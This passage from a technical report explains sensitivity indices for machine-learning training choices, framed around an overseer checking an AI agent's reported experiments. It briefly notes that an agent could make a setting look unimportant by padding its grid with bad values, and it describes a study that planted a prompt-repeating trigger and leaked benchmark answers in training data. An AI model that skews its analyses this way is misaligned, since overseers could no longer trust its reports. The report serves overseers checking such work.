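| M, Muon | −0.0506 | 17.6% | 20.2% |
| H, Gated DeltaNet hybrid | −0.0365 | 9.2% | 10.3% |
| S, extra normalisation | −0.0194 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| G, attention gate | +0.0018 | 0.02% | 1.5% |

The ten pairwise interactions account for the remaining 4.0 per cent of the variance. The mean dimension is 1.04, so by this measure the effects of the five changes are nearly additive. But predictions from the five main effects alone would have a root-mean-square error of about 0.012 on the 16 measured losses, more than three times the noise of a single run.

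The gate's total index is more than 60 times its first-order index. Nearly all of its share of the variance comes from interactions, mostly the one with Muon.

The first of the three assumptions behind these percentages is that both levels of every factor have equal weight. An on-off factor that is on with probability p contributes p(1 − p)c² to the variance, which is largest when p = 0.5. If the overseer is 90 per cent sure that experts will stay in the configuration, the experts' contribution falls to 36 per cent of its value at p = 0.5, and their share of the variance falls to about 45 per cent, ignoring interactions.

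The calculation also sets all interactions among three or more changes to zero. Each squared contrast is the square of a sum of two effects, and Sengupta warns that a small contrast could result from two large effects with opposite signs. The failed prediction of the baseline suggests that some higher-order effects exist. If the error of 0.020 came from ten three-factor interactions of −0.002 each, they would account for only about 0.3 per cent of the variance, so an error of this size in one configuration can have almost no effect on the indices.

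The calculation does not subtract seed noise, which increases each squared contrast by the square of its standard error on average, about 0.0000016 here. That is about half of the gate's squared contrast, so the gate's 0.02 per cent could easily be zero, but the noise hardly affects the other percentages. If the run noise had been 0.020, the estimate from Lenth's method, a gate with no effect would have had a total index of about 1.7 per cent.

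### Choosing what to study further

Analysts use first-order indices for *factor prioritisation*, deciding which uncertain factor to measure more precisely first. Prieur's example is an equation for a substance that drifts, spreads and reacts, with the rate of each process known only to within a range. The first-order indices for the size of the final solution are 0.02 for drift, 0.73 for spreading and 0.25 for reaction. A laboratory that can measure only one of the three rates more precisely should choose the spreading rate. The indices add up to 0.99, so interactions contribute little and the ranking is reliable. Sobol′ cautions that such a ranking is insufficient when the sum is much less than 1.

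In a training configuration the settings are already known, so the overseer has to choose which decision to use runs on. In Sengupta's study this is clearly the decision about experts, which produced two thirds of the variance. The overseer can then settle that decision and recalculate. If experts are always on, the effect of each other change is its average effect plus its interaction with experts, which for Muon is −0.0506 − 0.0092 = −0.0598. Muon then accounts for 58 per cent of the remaining variance, the hybrid for 21 per cent and normalisation for 15 per cent. Normalisation's original share was only 2.6 per cent partly because experts made the total variance so large.

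A large share of the variance shows only that a decision affects the loss, not in which direction. Because the contrasts are squared, the table would look the same if experts had raised the loss by 0.0983 instead of lowering it.

### Choosing what to fix

The other standard use is *factor fixing*, where the analyst looks for factors that can be held at one value. This requires the total index, because a factor can have a first-order index of zero and still affect the output, as X₃ does in the Ishigami function. Plischke and Borgonovo (2013), in *What about totals?*, state that the total index provides necessary and sufficient information on whether the output depends on a factor. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) gives the usual practical rule that an input with a low total index is unimportant and can stay at a default value.

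Freezing a factor whose total index is low but not zero still introduces some error. Let δ be the mean squared error from freezing the factor, divided by the variance of Y. Sobol′ proved that δ is never smaller than the factor's total index. If the analyst picks the frozen value at random, δ is on average twice the total index, and it is less than three times the total index at least half the time.

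δ can depend heavily on the choice of default. For X₃ in the Ishigami function, δ is lowest, at 0.24, when X₃ is frozen at about 2.1. It is 0.38 at zero, which looks like a natural default, and 2.4 at π. Freezing X₃ at π is therefore worse than ignoring all three factors and predicting the overall mean for every configuration, which gives a δ of 1.

An agent might propose dropping the gate from future experiments because its total index is only 1.5 per cent. The index is small partly because experts contributed so much to the variance. Switching the gate changes the loss by about 0.015 (again as a root mean square over the backgrounds), which is four times the run noise and three quarters of the average effect of normalisation. An overseer who would care about a difference that large shouldn't drop the gate because of its small index. Multiplying the total index by the variance gives a value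 in units of squared loss, which she can compare with the smallest difference that matters to her.

Freezing several factors at once adds to the risk. One of Sobol′'s examples is a product of eight terms, one for each factor. Two of the terms vary between 0 and 2, and the other six only between 0.75 and 1.25. Each of the six has a first-order index of 0.021 and a total index of about 0.04, so freezing any one of them would be reasonable. The two important factors and their interaction account for 0.329 + 0.329 + 0.110 = 0.768 of the variance. The other six therefore have a joint total index of 0.232, and freezing all of them produces a mean squared error of at least 23 per cent of the variance.

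A group's joint total index can't exceed the sum of its members' total indices, which here is 0.24. If an agent reports that it fixed 20 settings because each had a total index of 1 per cent, the overseer can work out that together they might account for up to a fifth of the variance.

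## Estimating sensitivity when every data point is a training run

Sengupta's 16 configurations were enough for a table of Sobol indices because every change was either on or off and the calculation ignored high-order interactions. If an analyst has ten factors, some of them numerical, and wants to assume nothing about interactions, they have to sample many configurations, including pairs that differ in only one factor.

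### Two tables with a column swapped

Puy, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, describe the standard scheme. The analyst draws N random configurations and lists them as the rows of a table, A. She draws N more for a second table, B. Then, for each of the k factors, she makes a copy of A and replaces that factor's column with the one from B. With three factors, one row of each table might look like this:

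| Table | Learning rate | Dropout | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 256 |
| B | 0.0010 | 0 | 512 |
| A with B's learning rate | 0.0010 | 0.1 | 256 |
| A with B's dropout | 0.0003 | 0 | 256 |
| A with B's batch size | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 512 |

She trains a model for every row of every table. Write Aᵢ for the copy of A with column i from B, and f for the outcome of a row. A row of A and the matching row of Aᵢ differ only in factor i, which gives the total index:

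Tᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σ [f(A) − f(Aᵢ)]² / Var(Y)

A row of B and the matching row of Aᵢ have factor i in common and nothing else. If their outcomes tend to be high or low together, factor i must be the reason, and this gives the first-order index:

Sᵢ ≈ [(1/N) Σ f(B) f(Aᵢ) − f₀²] / Var(Y)

The scheme uses k + 2 tables of N rows, so it takes N(k + 2) runs. With ten factors and N = 1,000, that is 12,000 runs, or 1,000 GPU-hours even if each run takes only five minutes.

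The formula for Tᵢ is Jansen's, one of eight that Puy and colleagues compared. The results of earlier comparisons depended on the researchers' choice of test function, so Puy and colleagues varied the function at random, along with the number of inputs (3 to 100), the number of runs (10 to 1,000) and the input distributions. Jansen's formula was among the most accurate both for ranking inputs and for estimating their indices.

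The N required depends on which index the analyst wants. If outcomes are roughly normal, the estimate of a small first-order index has a standard error of about 1/√N. With N = 1,000 that is 0.03, so 12,000 runs cannot distinguish an index of 0.02 from zero. The standard error of a total index is about √(2/N) times the index, or 4 per cent of its value with N = 1,000 and 32 per cent with N = 20. Total indices also don't need the runs from B, so 20 × 11 = 220 runs, or about 18 GPU-hours, would estimate all ten to within roughly a third of their values.

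That is much more efficient, but it can miss a factor that matters only in unusual backgrounds. If a factor has an effect in one configuration out of twenty, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of the 20 pairs includes one, and the factor's estimated total index would then be zero.

### Two ways to treat the seed

The formulas above take no account of seeds. Suppose that every run gets a fresh seed, that seed noise has variance s², and that the mean outcome varies between configurations with variance V. Each squared difference in Jansen's formula then grows by 2s² on average, so a factor that does nothing gets a total index of

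s² / (V + s²)

In Sengupta's figures, the standard deviation is 0.060 between configurations and 0.0036 between seeds, so seed noise alone would give a useless setting a total index of 0.4 per cent. If the standard deviation between seeds were 0.020, that index would be 10 per cent, and an agent that kept every setting with a total index above 5 per cent would keep all the useless ones. The numerator of the first-order formula doesn't have this bias, because it multiplies the outcomes of two runs whose noise is independent.

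One remedy is to treat the seed as noise and remove it. Averaging several seeds of each configuration divides s² by the number of seeds but multiplies the compute by the same number. Repeating only a few configurations to estimate s², then subtracting it from both the numerator and the denominator, usually takes less compute.

The alternative is to treat the seed as one more factor with its own column in the tables, which brings the example to 13,000 runs. The seed's total index is then the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if every setting were fixed. Its first-order index is the share that comes from seeds that do well or badly whatever the configuration. If the first-order index is close to the total, comparing two configurations at the same seed cancels most of the seed's effect. If it is close to zero, a seed's result with one configuration doesn't predict its result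 with another, and sharing seeds doesn't help.

An overseer who will retrain the model should treat the seed as noise, since she can't know in advance which seed will be lucky. Someone estimating how much of the spread across logged runs is due to luck should treat the seed as a factor.

### The Morris method

In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a way to screen many factors with far fewer runs, by repeating the one-at-a-time test from different starting points. The experimenter runs a random configuration, then changes one factor by a fixed step and runs again. She leaves that factor at its new value and changes the next, until she has changed every factor once. This walk over k factors takes k + 1 runs and gives one *elementary effect* for each factor, the change in outcome divided by the size of the step. She does r walks, usually 5 to 15, each from a new random start. Ten walks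 over ten factors take 10 × 11 = 110 runs, or about nine GPU-hours.

For each factor, she calculates the mean of its r effects, the mean of their absolute values, and their standard deviation. The eight-run example with changes A, B and C shows these three statistics when the walks happen to visit all four backgrounds equally often.

| Change | Effects in the four backgrounds | Mean | Mean size | Spread |
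|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.04, +0.01, −0.06, +0.01 | −0.020 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| B | −0.03, +0.02, −0.04, +0.03 | −0.005 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| C | −0.06, −0.08, −0.07, −0.07 | −0.070 | 0.070 | 0.007 |

B's mean effect is close to zero because its gains and losses cancel, but its mean absolute effect is the same as A's. The large spreads of A and B show that their effects depend on the settings of the other factors, while C lowers the loss by about the same amount whatever those settings are. For on-off factors, the first-order index is proportional to the squared mean effect, and the total index is proportional to the squared mean plus the squared spread.

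Seed noise alone can produce all of this. A change with no effect still produces elementary effects with a standard deviation of 1.4s and a mean absolute value of about 1.1s. When s is 0.02, these are 0.028 and 0.023, close to the rows for A and B. The experimenter needs to repeat one configuration a few times to tell whether a spread of 0.03 comes from an interaction or from noise.

A large spread can also come from a curved effect without any interaction. Suppose the loss is lowest in the middle of the range of learning rates and rises equally on both sides. A step from the low end to the middle lowers the loss, and a step from the middle to the high end raises it. The mean effect is zero and the spread is large even if the learning rate interacts with nothing, so Morris's measures cannot distinguish curvature from interaction.

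### Surrogates and their errors

A *surrogate* is a statistical model fitted to completed runs. The analyst trains models at a few hundred well-spread configurations, fits the surrogate to the outcomes, and applies the two-table scheme to the surrogate, which can be evaluated 12,000 times with almost no compute. For some surrogates, such as sums of polynomials, the indices can be calculated directly from the fitted coefficients.

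The resulting indices describe the surrogate, so they can differ from those of the real system. Let E be the surrogate's root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, so that the surrogate explains a share 1 − E² of the variance. Panin (2019) proves in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* that no first-order or total index can be wrong by more than E, and that an index whose true value is zero can't be estimated at more than E².

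| Share of variance the surrogate explains | Largest possible error in any index | Largest estimate for an index that is really zero |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Even a surrogate that explains 90 per cent of the variance could turn a true index of 0.5 into one of about 0.2 or 0.8. These are worst cases, but Panin constructs functions that reach the general bound, so nobody can tighten it without assuming more about the system. The last column shows that a factor must have some effect if the surrogate's total index for it is larger than the unexplained share of the variance.

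The rule depends on an accurate estimate of E, which has to come from runs not used to fit the surrogate. Those runs also contain seed noise, so the measured error will exceed the surrogate's real error and the bound will be pessimistic. An agent could avoid this by fixing one seed for every run. Panin counts a system whose random-number generator the analyst controls as noiseless, and the guaranteed error then shrinks faster as runs accumulate. With ten factors and a smoothness of 2 (roughly, a surface with two derivatives), the guarantees for one family of surrogates imply that halving the error takes about 32 times as many runs without noise and 128 times as many with it. Both multiples are discouraging, and surrogates are useful in practice mainly because real response surfaces are often simpler than the worst case. Fixing the seed also has drawbacks. The guarantee assumes that the surface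 is smooth, but the fractal pictures in Sohl-Dickstein's work come from holding the seed fixed. The guarantee would also cover only one seed's surface, when the overseer cares about the average over seeds.

Koermer and Klein (2025) fitted a surrogate to real training runs in *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters*. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, so its predictions come with a measure of uncertainty. Koermer and Klein trained small networks of this kind on data from two simple formulas, with two versions of the training loss, and varied seven settings, including the learning rate, the number of training steps and the width of the network. For each of the four combinations of formula and loss, they used 750 configurations from a *Latin hypercube*, a design that spreads the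 values of every factor evenly over its range. Their surrogate was a Gaussian process, a smooth model that also estimates its own uncertainty, with parameters that could differ between regions of the space. For each plausible version of the surrogate, the software evaluated 63,000 points, which is the 7,000 × (7 + 2) evaluations that the two-table scheme requires with N = 7,000.

They measured both prediction error and the quality of the uncertainty estimates, for eight analyses in all. In every analysis, the learning rate had the largest first-order index (0.09 to 0.23) and the largest total index (0.69 to 0.94). The other six settings had first-order indices of at most 0.09, but their total indices ranged from 0.18 to 0.79. The first-order indices of all seven settings add up to at most 0.49. The total indices add up to a mean dimension of 2.8 to 5.1, compared with 1.04 in Sengupta's study.

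Part of the difference comes from the ranges. Koermer and Klein let the learning rate vary by a factor of 1,000, from 0.0005 to 0.5, while Sengupta had already tuned it for each optimiser. Where many configurations fail, the settings interact strongly, because whether a high learning rate ruins a run depends on the other settings. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (2026) compared methods on three simulators and found that they mostly ranked the factors alike. It describes the choice of ranges as a critical issue for all of them. An overseer who receives a table of indices from an agent should probably ask about the ranges before the method.

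The surrogate may also have contributed to the apparent interactions. Koermer and Klein trained one network per configuration, so the surrogate had to separate noise from real differences, and their software leaves the noise out of the indices. If a surrogate fits some noise as structure, the result will look like interactions, because noise doesn't follow any single setting. Koermer and Klein can't identify which settings interact, and they warn that the learning rate with the best average result may not be the best for a particular configuration.

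### Functional ANOVA on a random forest

Machine-learning researchers more often use a different surrogate, the *random forest*, which averages many decision trees. In 2014 Frank Hutter and colleagues introduced a method they called *functional ANOVA*, after the analysis of variance. It fits a random forest to a log of runs, then breaks down the forest's predictions using the same decomposition that underlies the Sobol indices.

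Trees make the arithmetic easy, since each tree cuts the space into boxes and predicts a constant in each. Take an invented tree that first asks whether the learning rate is in the top quarter of its range. If it is, the tree predicts a loss of 8, because training diverges there. Otherwise it predicts 3.8 with a data filter and 3.9 without. To find the average prediction with the filter on, the computer weights each box by the share of the space it fills:

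0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 3.8 = 4.85

With the filter off, the loss averages 4.925. The loss averages 8 in the top quarter of the learning-rate range and 3.85 elsewhere. The variance is 3.23 for the learning-rate averages and 0.0014 for the filter averages, so the filter's index is 0.04 per cent. But the filter lowers the loss by 0.1 in every configuration that trains, which is twice the gain from Muon in Sengupta's study.

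Logged runs can also give misleading estimates, because an automatic search clusters its runs around good settings and leaves the forest with little data elsewhere. The variance calculation still weights those sparse regions by their full volume, so much of the variance may come from boxes where the forest's predictions are unreliable.

*Design Choices That Matter* (Gholami Shiri, Tuba and colleagues, 2026) applies functional ANOVA to published results for classifiers that assign several labels to an aerial or satellite image. One analysis covers 48 models and the other 20, each on seven datasets. In the first, single choices account for most of the variance, and on some datasets one choice explains over 80 per cent. The most important choice depends on the dataset. On the three largest, with more than 100,000 images each, it was whether training updated all of a pretrained network's weights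 or only its last layer. On the smallest, with 216 images, the architecture mattered more, and older, simpler networks did better. The second analysis compared architectures and ways of initialising them, and the interaction between the two accounted for 8 to 20 per cent of the variance.

Gholami Shiri and colleagues support these numbers with the forest's fit to its training data, which had a median of 0.966 in the first analysis and 0.831 in the second. By Panin's bound, a fit of 0.831 allows an error of up to 0.41 in any index, far more than the interactions they report, even if the forest predicts new combinations as well as the ones it has seen. The forest may also have been unnecessary. The 48 models form a full factorial design, with every combination of eight architectures, two fine-tuning strategies and three ways of producing predictions, so averaging over the grid would give the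 indices without any surrogate error.

### Settings that exist only when another is on

The two-table scheme doesn't work for conditional settings such as momentum, because swapping in a momentum value is meaningless when the optimiser doesn't use momentum. Some tools fill in a default value for the missing setting. Optuna, a widely used search tool, leaves conditional settings out of its importance scores by default.

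Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe (2026), in *Conditional PED-ANOVA*, offer a better treatment. They build on PED-ANOVA, an earlier method that scores settings only among the good runs, which avoids the problem of the diverging quarter. It takes a larger set of good runs, say the best half, and a smaller one, say the best tenth, and checks whether each setting is distributed differently in the two. If the best tenth has the same mix of learning rates as the best half, then within the good region the learning rate doesn't matter. For a setting with share qⱼ at value j in the larger set and pⱼ in the smaller, the score is proportional to

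Σ qⱼ (pⱼ/qⱼ − 1)²

This needs only one simple distribution per setting, so it is fast, but it says nothing about interactions.

Suppose 60 per cent of the best half of runs use an optimiser with momentum, and 90 per cent of the best tenth do. Suppose also that the value of momentum makes no difference, so among the runs that have it the values are spread identically in both sets. The optimiser's score is

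0.6 × (0.9/0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.1/0.4 − 1)² = 0.375

If the analyst treats "absent" as another value of momentum for the other runs, momentum also scores 0.375. Every numerical value of momentum is 1.5 times as common in the best tenth, but only because the optimiser is. The analyst would then rate the two settings as equally important, and an agent might use its next hundred runs to tune momentum.

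Baba and colleagues prove that, in general, a dependent setting's raw score is at least as large as that of the setting it depends on. They correct this by splitting the dependent setting's variance into variance between regimes (momentum present or absent) and variance within each regime, and keeping only the variance within regimes. In the example, momentum's score becomes zero and the optimiser's stays at 0.375. The corrected score corresponds to a sensible counterfactual, in which someone changes the momentum of a configuration that already has momentum.

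### Ten experiments in one training run

All these methods need many runs, which makes them infeasible for large models. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, which took eight GPUs 15 days, or 2,880 GPU-hours. The two-table scheme with ten factors would take 12,000 such runs.

They put ten experiments into that single run by replacing 1.8 per cent of the training data. One experiment added texts about invented people and governments to measure how many times a fact must appear before a model learns it. Others added arithmetic puzzles, leaked benchmark answers, or a trigger that makes the model repeat its prompt. The researchers compared the resulting model with one trained from the same initial weights, on data in the same order, without the experiments. Five of the ten experiments repeated published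 studies, and the results of all five agreed with the original conclusions.

Turning on all ten experiments in a single run works because each has its own outcome. Leaked answers should affect benchmark scores, and the trigger should affect how often the model repeats its prompt. For any outcome the experiments share, their effects are completely aliased. Validation loss was 2.6100 with the experiments and 2.6088 without, and we can't tell from the data how much each experiment contributed to that difference of 0.0012.

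The method therefore depends on the experiments not affecting each other's outcomes. Bordt and Pawelczyk call this *independence*, meaning that the outcome of experiment i has the same distribution whichever other experiments are in the run. To test it without full training runs, they trained a partly trained model for 100 more steps, with about 1 per cent of the data coming from a single experiment, and measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They did this for each experiment in turn, then with all of them together. To check that the test could detect dependence, they first tried it on ordinary benchmarks, where training on the answers to an easy science test raised the score on its harder companion by 6.2 points. They found no significant effects between the ten experiments, and tests on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters gave the same result.

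Most entries in this test measure how experiment j affects the outcome of i when i is absent, whereas independence concerns the effect of j when i is present. A model that has never seen the invented facts will fail questions about them whether or not it has practised arithmetic, so this comparison can't show whether arithmetic practice interferes with learning the facts. The run with all the experiments together does test their effects in each other's presence, and its results were close to those of the separate runs. However, it could still miss two interactions that cancel each other out.

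The noise estimate also covers only variation along one run, not between seeds. Bordt and Pawelczyk measured how much each score fluctuated over 2,000 further steps of ordinary training. In a side test over the first ten steps, shuffling the data appeared to change the loss more than adding the experiments did.

Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend the approach for outcomes that respond strongly to small changes in the data, and advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour. It doesn't help with most factors in a training configuration, because a run can't have two learning rates or two architectures at once. It also seems a poor fit for the overseer's doubtful data source, because she wants to know the effect of leaving that source out. One of the ten experiments also required the model never to see certain texts, and it was the only one the independence test couldn't handle, because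 the partly trained model had already read them and withholding them for another 100 steps made no difference.

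## What a sensitivity index says about one particular change

As Gao and Zhao stress, the total index already has a counterfactual definition, because it measures how far the outcome moves when someone redraws one factor of a random configuration. The overseer's question has the same form, but she wants to know how much the loss would rise or fall after one particular change to one particular configuration.

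An older formula that Gao and Zhao use, the *anchored decomposition*, connects the two. Choose a configuration w as the anchor and a second configuration w′. The anchored effect of the first factor is

f(w′₁, w₂) − f(w₁, w₂)

which is what a one-at-a-time test from w measures. The second factor's anchored effect is f(w₁, w′₂) − f(w₁, w₂), and the anchored interaction is the sum from the four-number example, f(w′₁, w′₂) − f(w′₁, w₂) − f(w₁, w′₂) + f(w₁, w₂). Adding both effects and the interaction to the outcome at the anchor gives f(w′) exactly, whether or not the factors are independent. A factor's total index squares its anchored effect and averages it over every anchor and every replacement value. In other words, it summarises the answers that all possible overseers would get, each holding a different configuration and making a different change.

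### A small index and sixteen different effects

The attention gate in Sengupta's study of five changes shows how much that summary can hide. The gate's average effect on the loss was +0.0018, which is within the noise, and its total index was about 1.5 per cent. Here are the average losses for the four combinations of the gate and the Muon optimiser, as differences from the mean of the whole study:

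| | Without Muon | With Muon |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the gate** | +0.0302 | −0.0320 |
| **With the gate** | +0.0204 | −0.0186 |

Adding the gate lowers the loss by about 0.010 without Muon and raises it by about 0.013 with Muon. These are *conditional effects*, the effects of one factor at a stated level of another. An *interaction plot* of the same table has Muon (off or on) on the horizontal axis, loss on the vertical axis and one line for each level of the gate. The lines cross here, so whether to add the gate depends on the optimiser. These results assume, as before, that higher-order effects are negligible.

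Under the same assumption, an analyst can condition on all four of the other changes. The gate's effect in a given background is its average effect, plus its interaction with each change that is present, minus its interaction with each change that is absent. The single index of 1.5 per cent covers 16 backgrounds, across which the gate's effect ranges from −0.023 (with extra normalisation and experts only) to +0.027 (with Muon and the hybrid attention layers only).

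For Sengupta's best configuration, which has all five changes, the sum is +0.0026, so removing the gate should lower the loss by 0.0026. The standard error from seed noise alone is about 0.0029, and the same kind of prediction was off by 0.020 for the plain baseline, so the contrasts cannot determine even the sign of this effect. A direct test would need two new runs of the configuration without the gate, since two runs with it already exist. The difference would have a standard error of about 0.0036 and would require no assumption about interactions. This test could detect an effect of 0.013, but not one of 0.003.

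The overseer also has to make the same change as the study. When Sengupta switched the gate on, the feed-forward layers also shrank from 1,408 units to 1,240, which kept the number of active parameters about the same. If the overseer deletes the code for the gate and leaves the layers narrow, she gets a configuration that these contrasts don't cover.

The squaring removes the direction of an effect from the index. Garouani and Barhrhouj (2025), in *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis*, criticize functional ANOVA, the version of these indices that machine-learning researchers calculate with a random forest, for attributing variance to a setting without indicating whether to increase or decrease it. (They also say, incorrectly, that it assumes an additive model, but the decomposition has terms for interactions.) Their alternative, MetaSHAP,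 draws on the results of over nine million trained models. For a new dataset, it finds similar past ones, fits a surrogate to their results, and calculates how much each value of a setting raises or lowers the predicted accuracy. This gives a direction, but the method smooths these contributions over configurations with different values of the other settings, so a change like the gate, which helps in some configurations and hurts in others, could still get a value near zero.

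Dividing by the variance also removes the units. If experts are always on, the gate's total index rises from 1.5 to 3.1 per cent because the total variance is smaller, but the typical size of the gate's effect (the root mean square over backgrounds) falls from 0.0146 to 0.0137.

The distribution of losses over seeds also may not show how a change affected one finished run. If a change leaves that distribution exactly as it was, it may have affected no seed, or it may have made the lucky seeds unlucky and the unlucky ones lucky. Gao and Zhao point out that data usually can't distinguish these cases, because nobody sees the same unit both with and without the change. Model training is an exception because the same seed can be run both ways, but the distinction doesn't matter for a decision about future runs.

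### Someone has to choose the ranges

Let Y = X₁ + X₂, with both factors uniform over ranges of width 1. The variance of a uniform factor is its width squared divided by 12, so each contributes 1/12 and has an index of 50 per cent. Doubling the range of X₁ raises its variance to 4/12 and its index to 80 per cent. Tripling the original range raises the index to 90 per cent. In all three cases, raising X₁ by 0.1 raises Y by 0.1.

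The number of levels matters in the same way. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model scores one point for each of two settings that is at its best value. The first setting has two possible values and the second has m + 1. If someone picks values at random, the variances are 1/4 and m/(m + 1)² respectively. With two values each, the settings have equal shares of the total variance. With ten values for the second, its variance falls to 0.09 and its share to 26 per cent, although setting it correctly is still worth one point. An agent could therefore make a setting look less important by adding eight bad values to its grid.

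*Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, a practical comparison of seven methods on two river models and one crop model, found the choice of parameter ranges critical for every method and shows how much work that choice takes. The statisticians call setting the limits of the ranges "an extremely crucial step". They did it together with the scientists who use the models, who reconsidered which parameters to study after seeing the first results. Agreement among the methods on how to rank the parameters doesn't show that the ranges are right, because the ranges are an input to every method.

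Those scientists could aim for a range that contained the soil parameter's true value. A learning rate has no true value, so whether its range should run from 0.0001 to 0.001 or from 0.00001 to 0.01 depends on which choices someone wants to compare.

One precaution is to vary the assumptions and see how much the indices change. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) proposes giving each input a wide interval with more probability near its nominal value, calculating the indices, and then altering the distributions in the ways that change the indices most. An overseer could ask an agent for a simpler version that calculates the indices for two or three different ranges. This takes no new training runs if the agent has a surrogate that covers the widest range.

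### Factors that move together, or can't

Everything so far assumes independent factors, which logged runs seldom have. Take Y = X₁ + X₂ again, but let both factors be normal with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The variance of Y is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. Knowing X₁ also gives information about X₂, so the average of Y given X₁ is 1.5X₁, with variance 2.25. Each first-order index is therefore 75 per cent, and together they make 150 per cent, even though the factors don't interact. Fixing X₂ leaves a variance of 0.75, so each total index is only 25 per cent, whereas with independent factors a total index can never be smaller than the first-order index.

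Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, use functions like this one to show that the shares no longer add up to the variance of Y. Statisticians have a decomposition for dependent inputs, but it can give a factor negative importance, so a factor that the function ignores would score zero and outrank one that matters. The decomposition also isn't available when some combinations of levels never occur.

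Such gaps are common in practice. Owen and Prieur give the example of a sea turtle's weight, with one factor for whether the turtle is male and another for whether it is carrying eggs. In training, a large model and a large batch might each fit in memory but not together. *Sobol' indices for problems defined in non-rectangular domains* (2016) shows that the formulas for the first-order and total indices still apply to a space with parts missing. But the indices are usually estimated by changing one factor and keeping the rest, and a training run with the large model can't switch to the large batch.

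Owen and Prieur recommend *Shapley effects* instead. For a given order of the factors, the analyst learns their values one by one and credits each factor with the increase in the share of variance explained. A factor's Shapley effect is its average credit over all orders. In the correlated example, whichever factor comes first gets 75 per cent and the other gets 25, so each has a Shapley effect of 50 per cent. Shapley effects are never negative, add up to 100 per cent, and exist even when some combinations of values are impossible.

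Shapley effects still don't answer the overseer's question. Suppose the loss is 3.90 with a small model and a small batch, 3.80 with a large model and a small batch, and 3.88 with a small model and a large batch, and that these three configurations are equally likely. By Owen and Prieur's formula, the Shapley effects are 93 per cent for model size and 7 per cent for batch size. Someone deciding what to train needs the differences in loss. From the small configuration, the large model lowers the loss by 0.10 and the large batch lowers it by 0.02. Switching from the large model to the large batch raises it by 0.08. This hardware can't run the large model with the large batch, and you can't tell that from the 7 per cent share.

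Shapley effects can also assign variance to a factor that has no effect on the output. Owen and Prieur show that if Y = X₁ and X₂ has a correlation of ρ with X₁, X₂ gets a share of ρ²/2, which is about 40 per cent at a correlation of 0.9. If engineers lengthened the warm-up in nearly every logged run where they made the model larger, warm-up length could get 40 per cent of the variance in loss even if changing it would not affect the loss.

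According to Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, sensitivity analysts call this "Shapley's joke". *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) had suggested using Shapley effects to decide which factors to freeze. Herin and colleagues accept that a factor with a Shapley effect near zero is safe to freeze, but object that a large one doesn't show that the function uses the factor. Their *proportional marginal effects* divide the variance so that a factor gets none if it adds no information once all the others are known. In the example, X₁ gets all the variance and X₂ gets none.

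Gao and Zhao address this problem with a diagram of which factors cause which. *Technical Report* (2026) applies this approach to COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. The procedure simulates an outcome, redraws the random component of one variable while keeping those of the others, and simulates the outcome again. The score can be wrong if the assumed diagram is wrong. For a training configuration, part of the diagram is often written in the code, where a line may calculate the learning rate from the batch size. An overseer who reads that line knows that changing the batch size would also change the learning rate.

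### Stating what to compare with

Wever and colleagues built HyperSHAP to separate questions that a single importance score runs together. It treats the settings of a training run as players in a game and assigns a value to every subset of them. The rule for assigning the value depends on the question:

- *Ablation* starts from a reference configuration, such as a library's defaults, and switches the settings in the subset to their values in the configuration of interest. The value is the resulting performance.
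- *Sensitivity* varies the settings in the subset at random, keeps the others at their defaults, and takes the variance of the performance.
- *Tunability* takes the best performance that anyone could reach by tuning only the settings in the subset.

HyperSHAP then divides the value of the full set among the settings and their interactions, using Shapley values and related formulas.

In the example with one point for each correct setting, the sensitivity scores are 0.25 and 0.09 whatever the defaults are. Each tunability score is 1 if both defaults are wrong and 0 if both are right. If an agent has delivered an optimal configuration, its overseer has nothing to gain from tuning but could not tell this from the sensitivity scores.

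Ablation and tunability can give different results too. Wever and colleagues analysed a tuned configuration for a transformer language model from a public benchmark with four optimiser settings. Under ablation, most of the improvement over the defaults came from the initial learning rate. Under tunability, the learning rate and the momentum were equally important, with a negative interaction between them. The search had improved the model by changing the learning rate, and ablation measured the effect of that change. Tunability also reflected that the search could have achieved a similar improvement by changing the momentum instead.

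Even an ablation score with a stated reference can mislead. In the four-number example from the start of the report, changes A and B together lower the loss by 0.02. Averaging over both orders of adding them gives A a Shapley credit of 0.015 and B a credit of 0.005. Both changes therefore look useful, but removing either one from the delivered configuration lowers the loss. The Shapley credits divide up the difference between the configuration with both changes and the one with neither. To find the effect of removing A, the overseer only needs to compare the loss of the delivered configuration with the loss of the one without A.

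Wever and colleagues also tested HyperSHAP against functional ANOVA. For each of several datasets in a benchmark of small neural networks, they used functional ANOVA, the sensitivity game and the tunability game separately to pick the two most important settings, then ran searches that could tune only the chosen pair. They report that the searches guided by tunability did best overall, followed by sensitivity and then functional ANOVA. The pairs picked using tunability and functional ANOVA shared one setting on seven of the nine datasets they list and none on the other two.

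This is good evidence that the choice of question matters, but the test favours tunability because it measures how much a search gains from tuning, as tunability itself does. Part of the gap may also arise because the functional ANOVA scores covered each setting alone, while the Shapley values included a share of the interactions. The searches also didn't train any networks, because the benchmark supplies a surrogate's predictions instead. Wever and colleagues sampled 10,000 configurations to approximate the best performance for each subset. With 1,000 or fewer, the explanations were unstable and showed interactions that faded as they sampled more. An agent that had to train a real model for every sample couldn't feasibly take 10,000.

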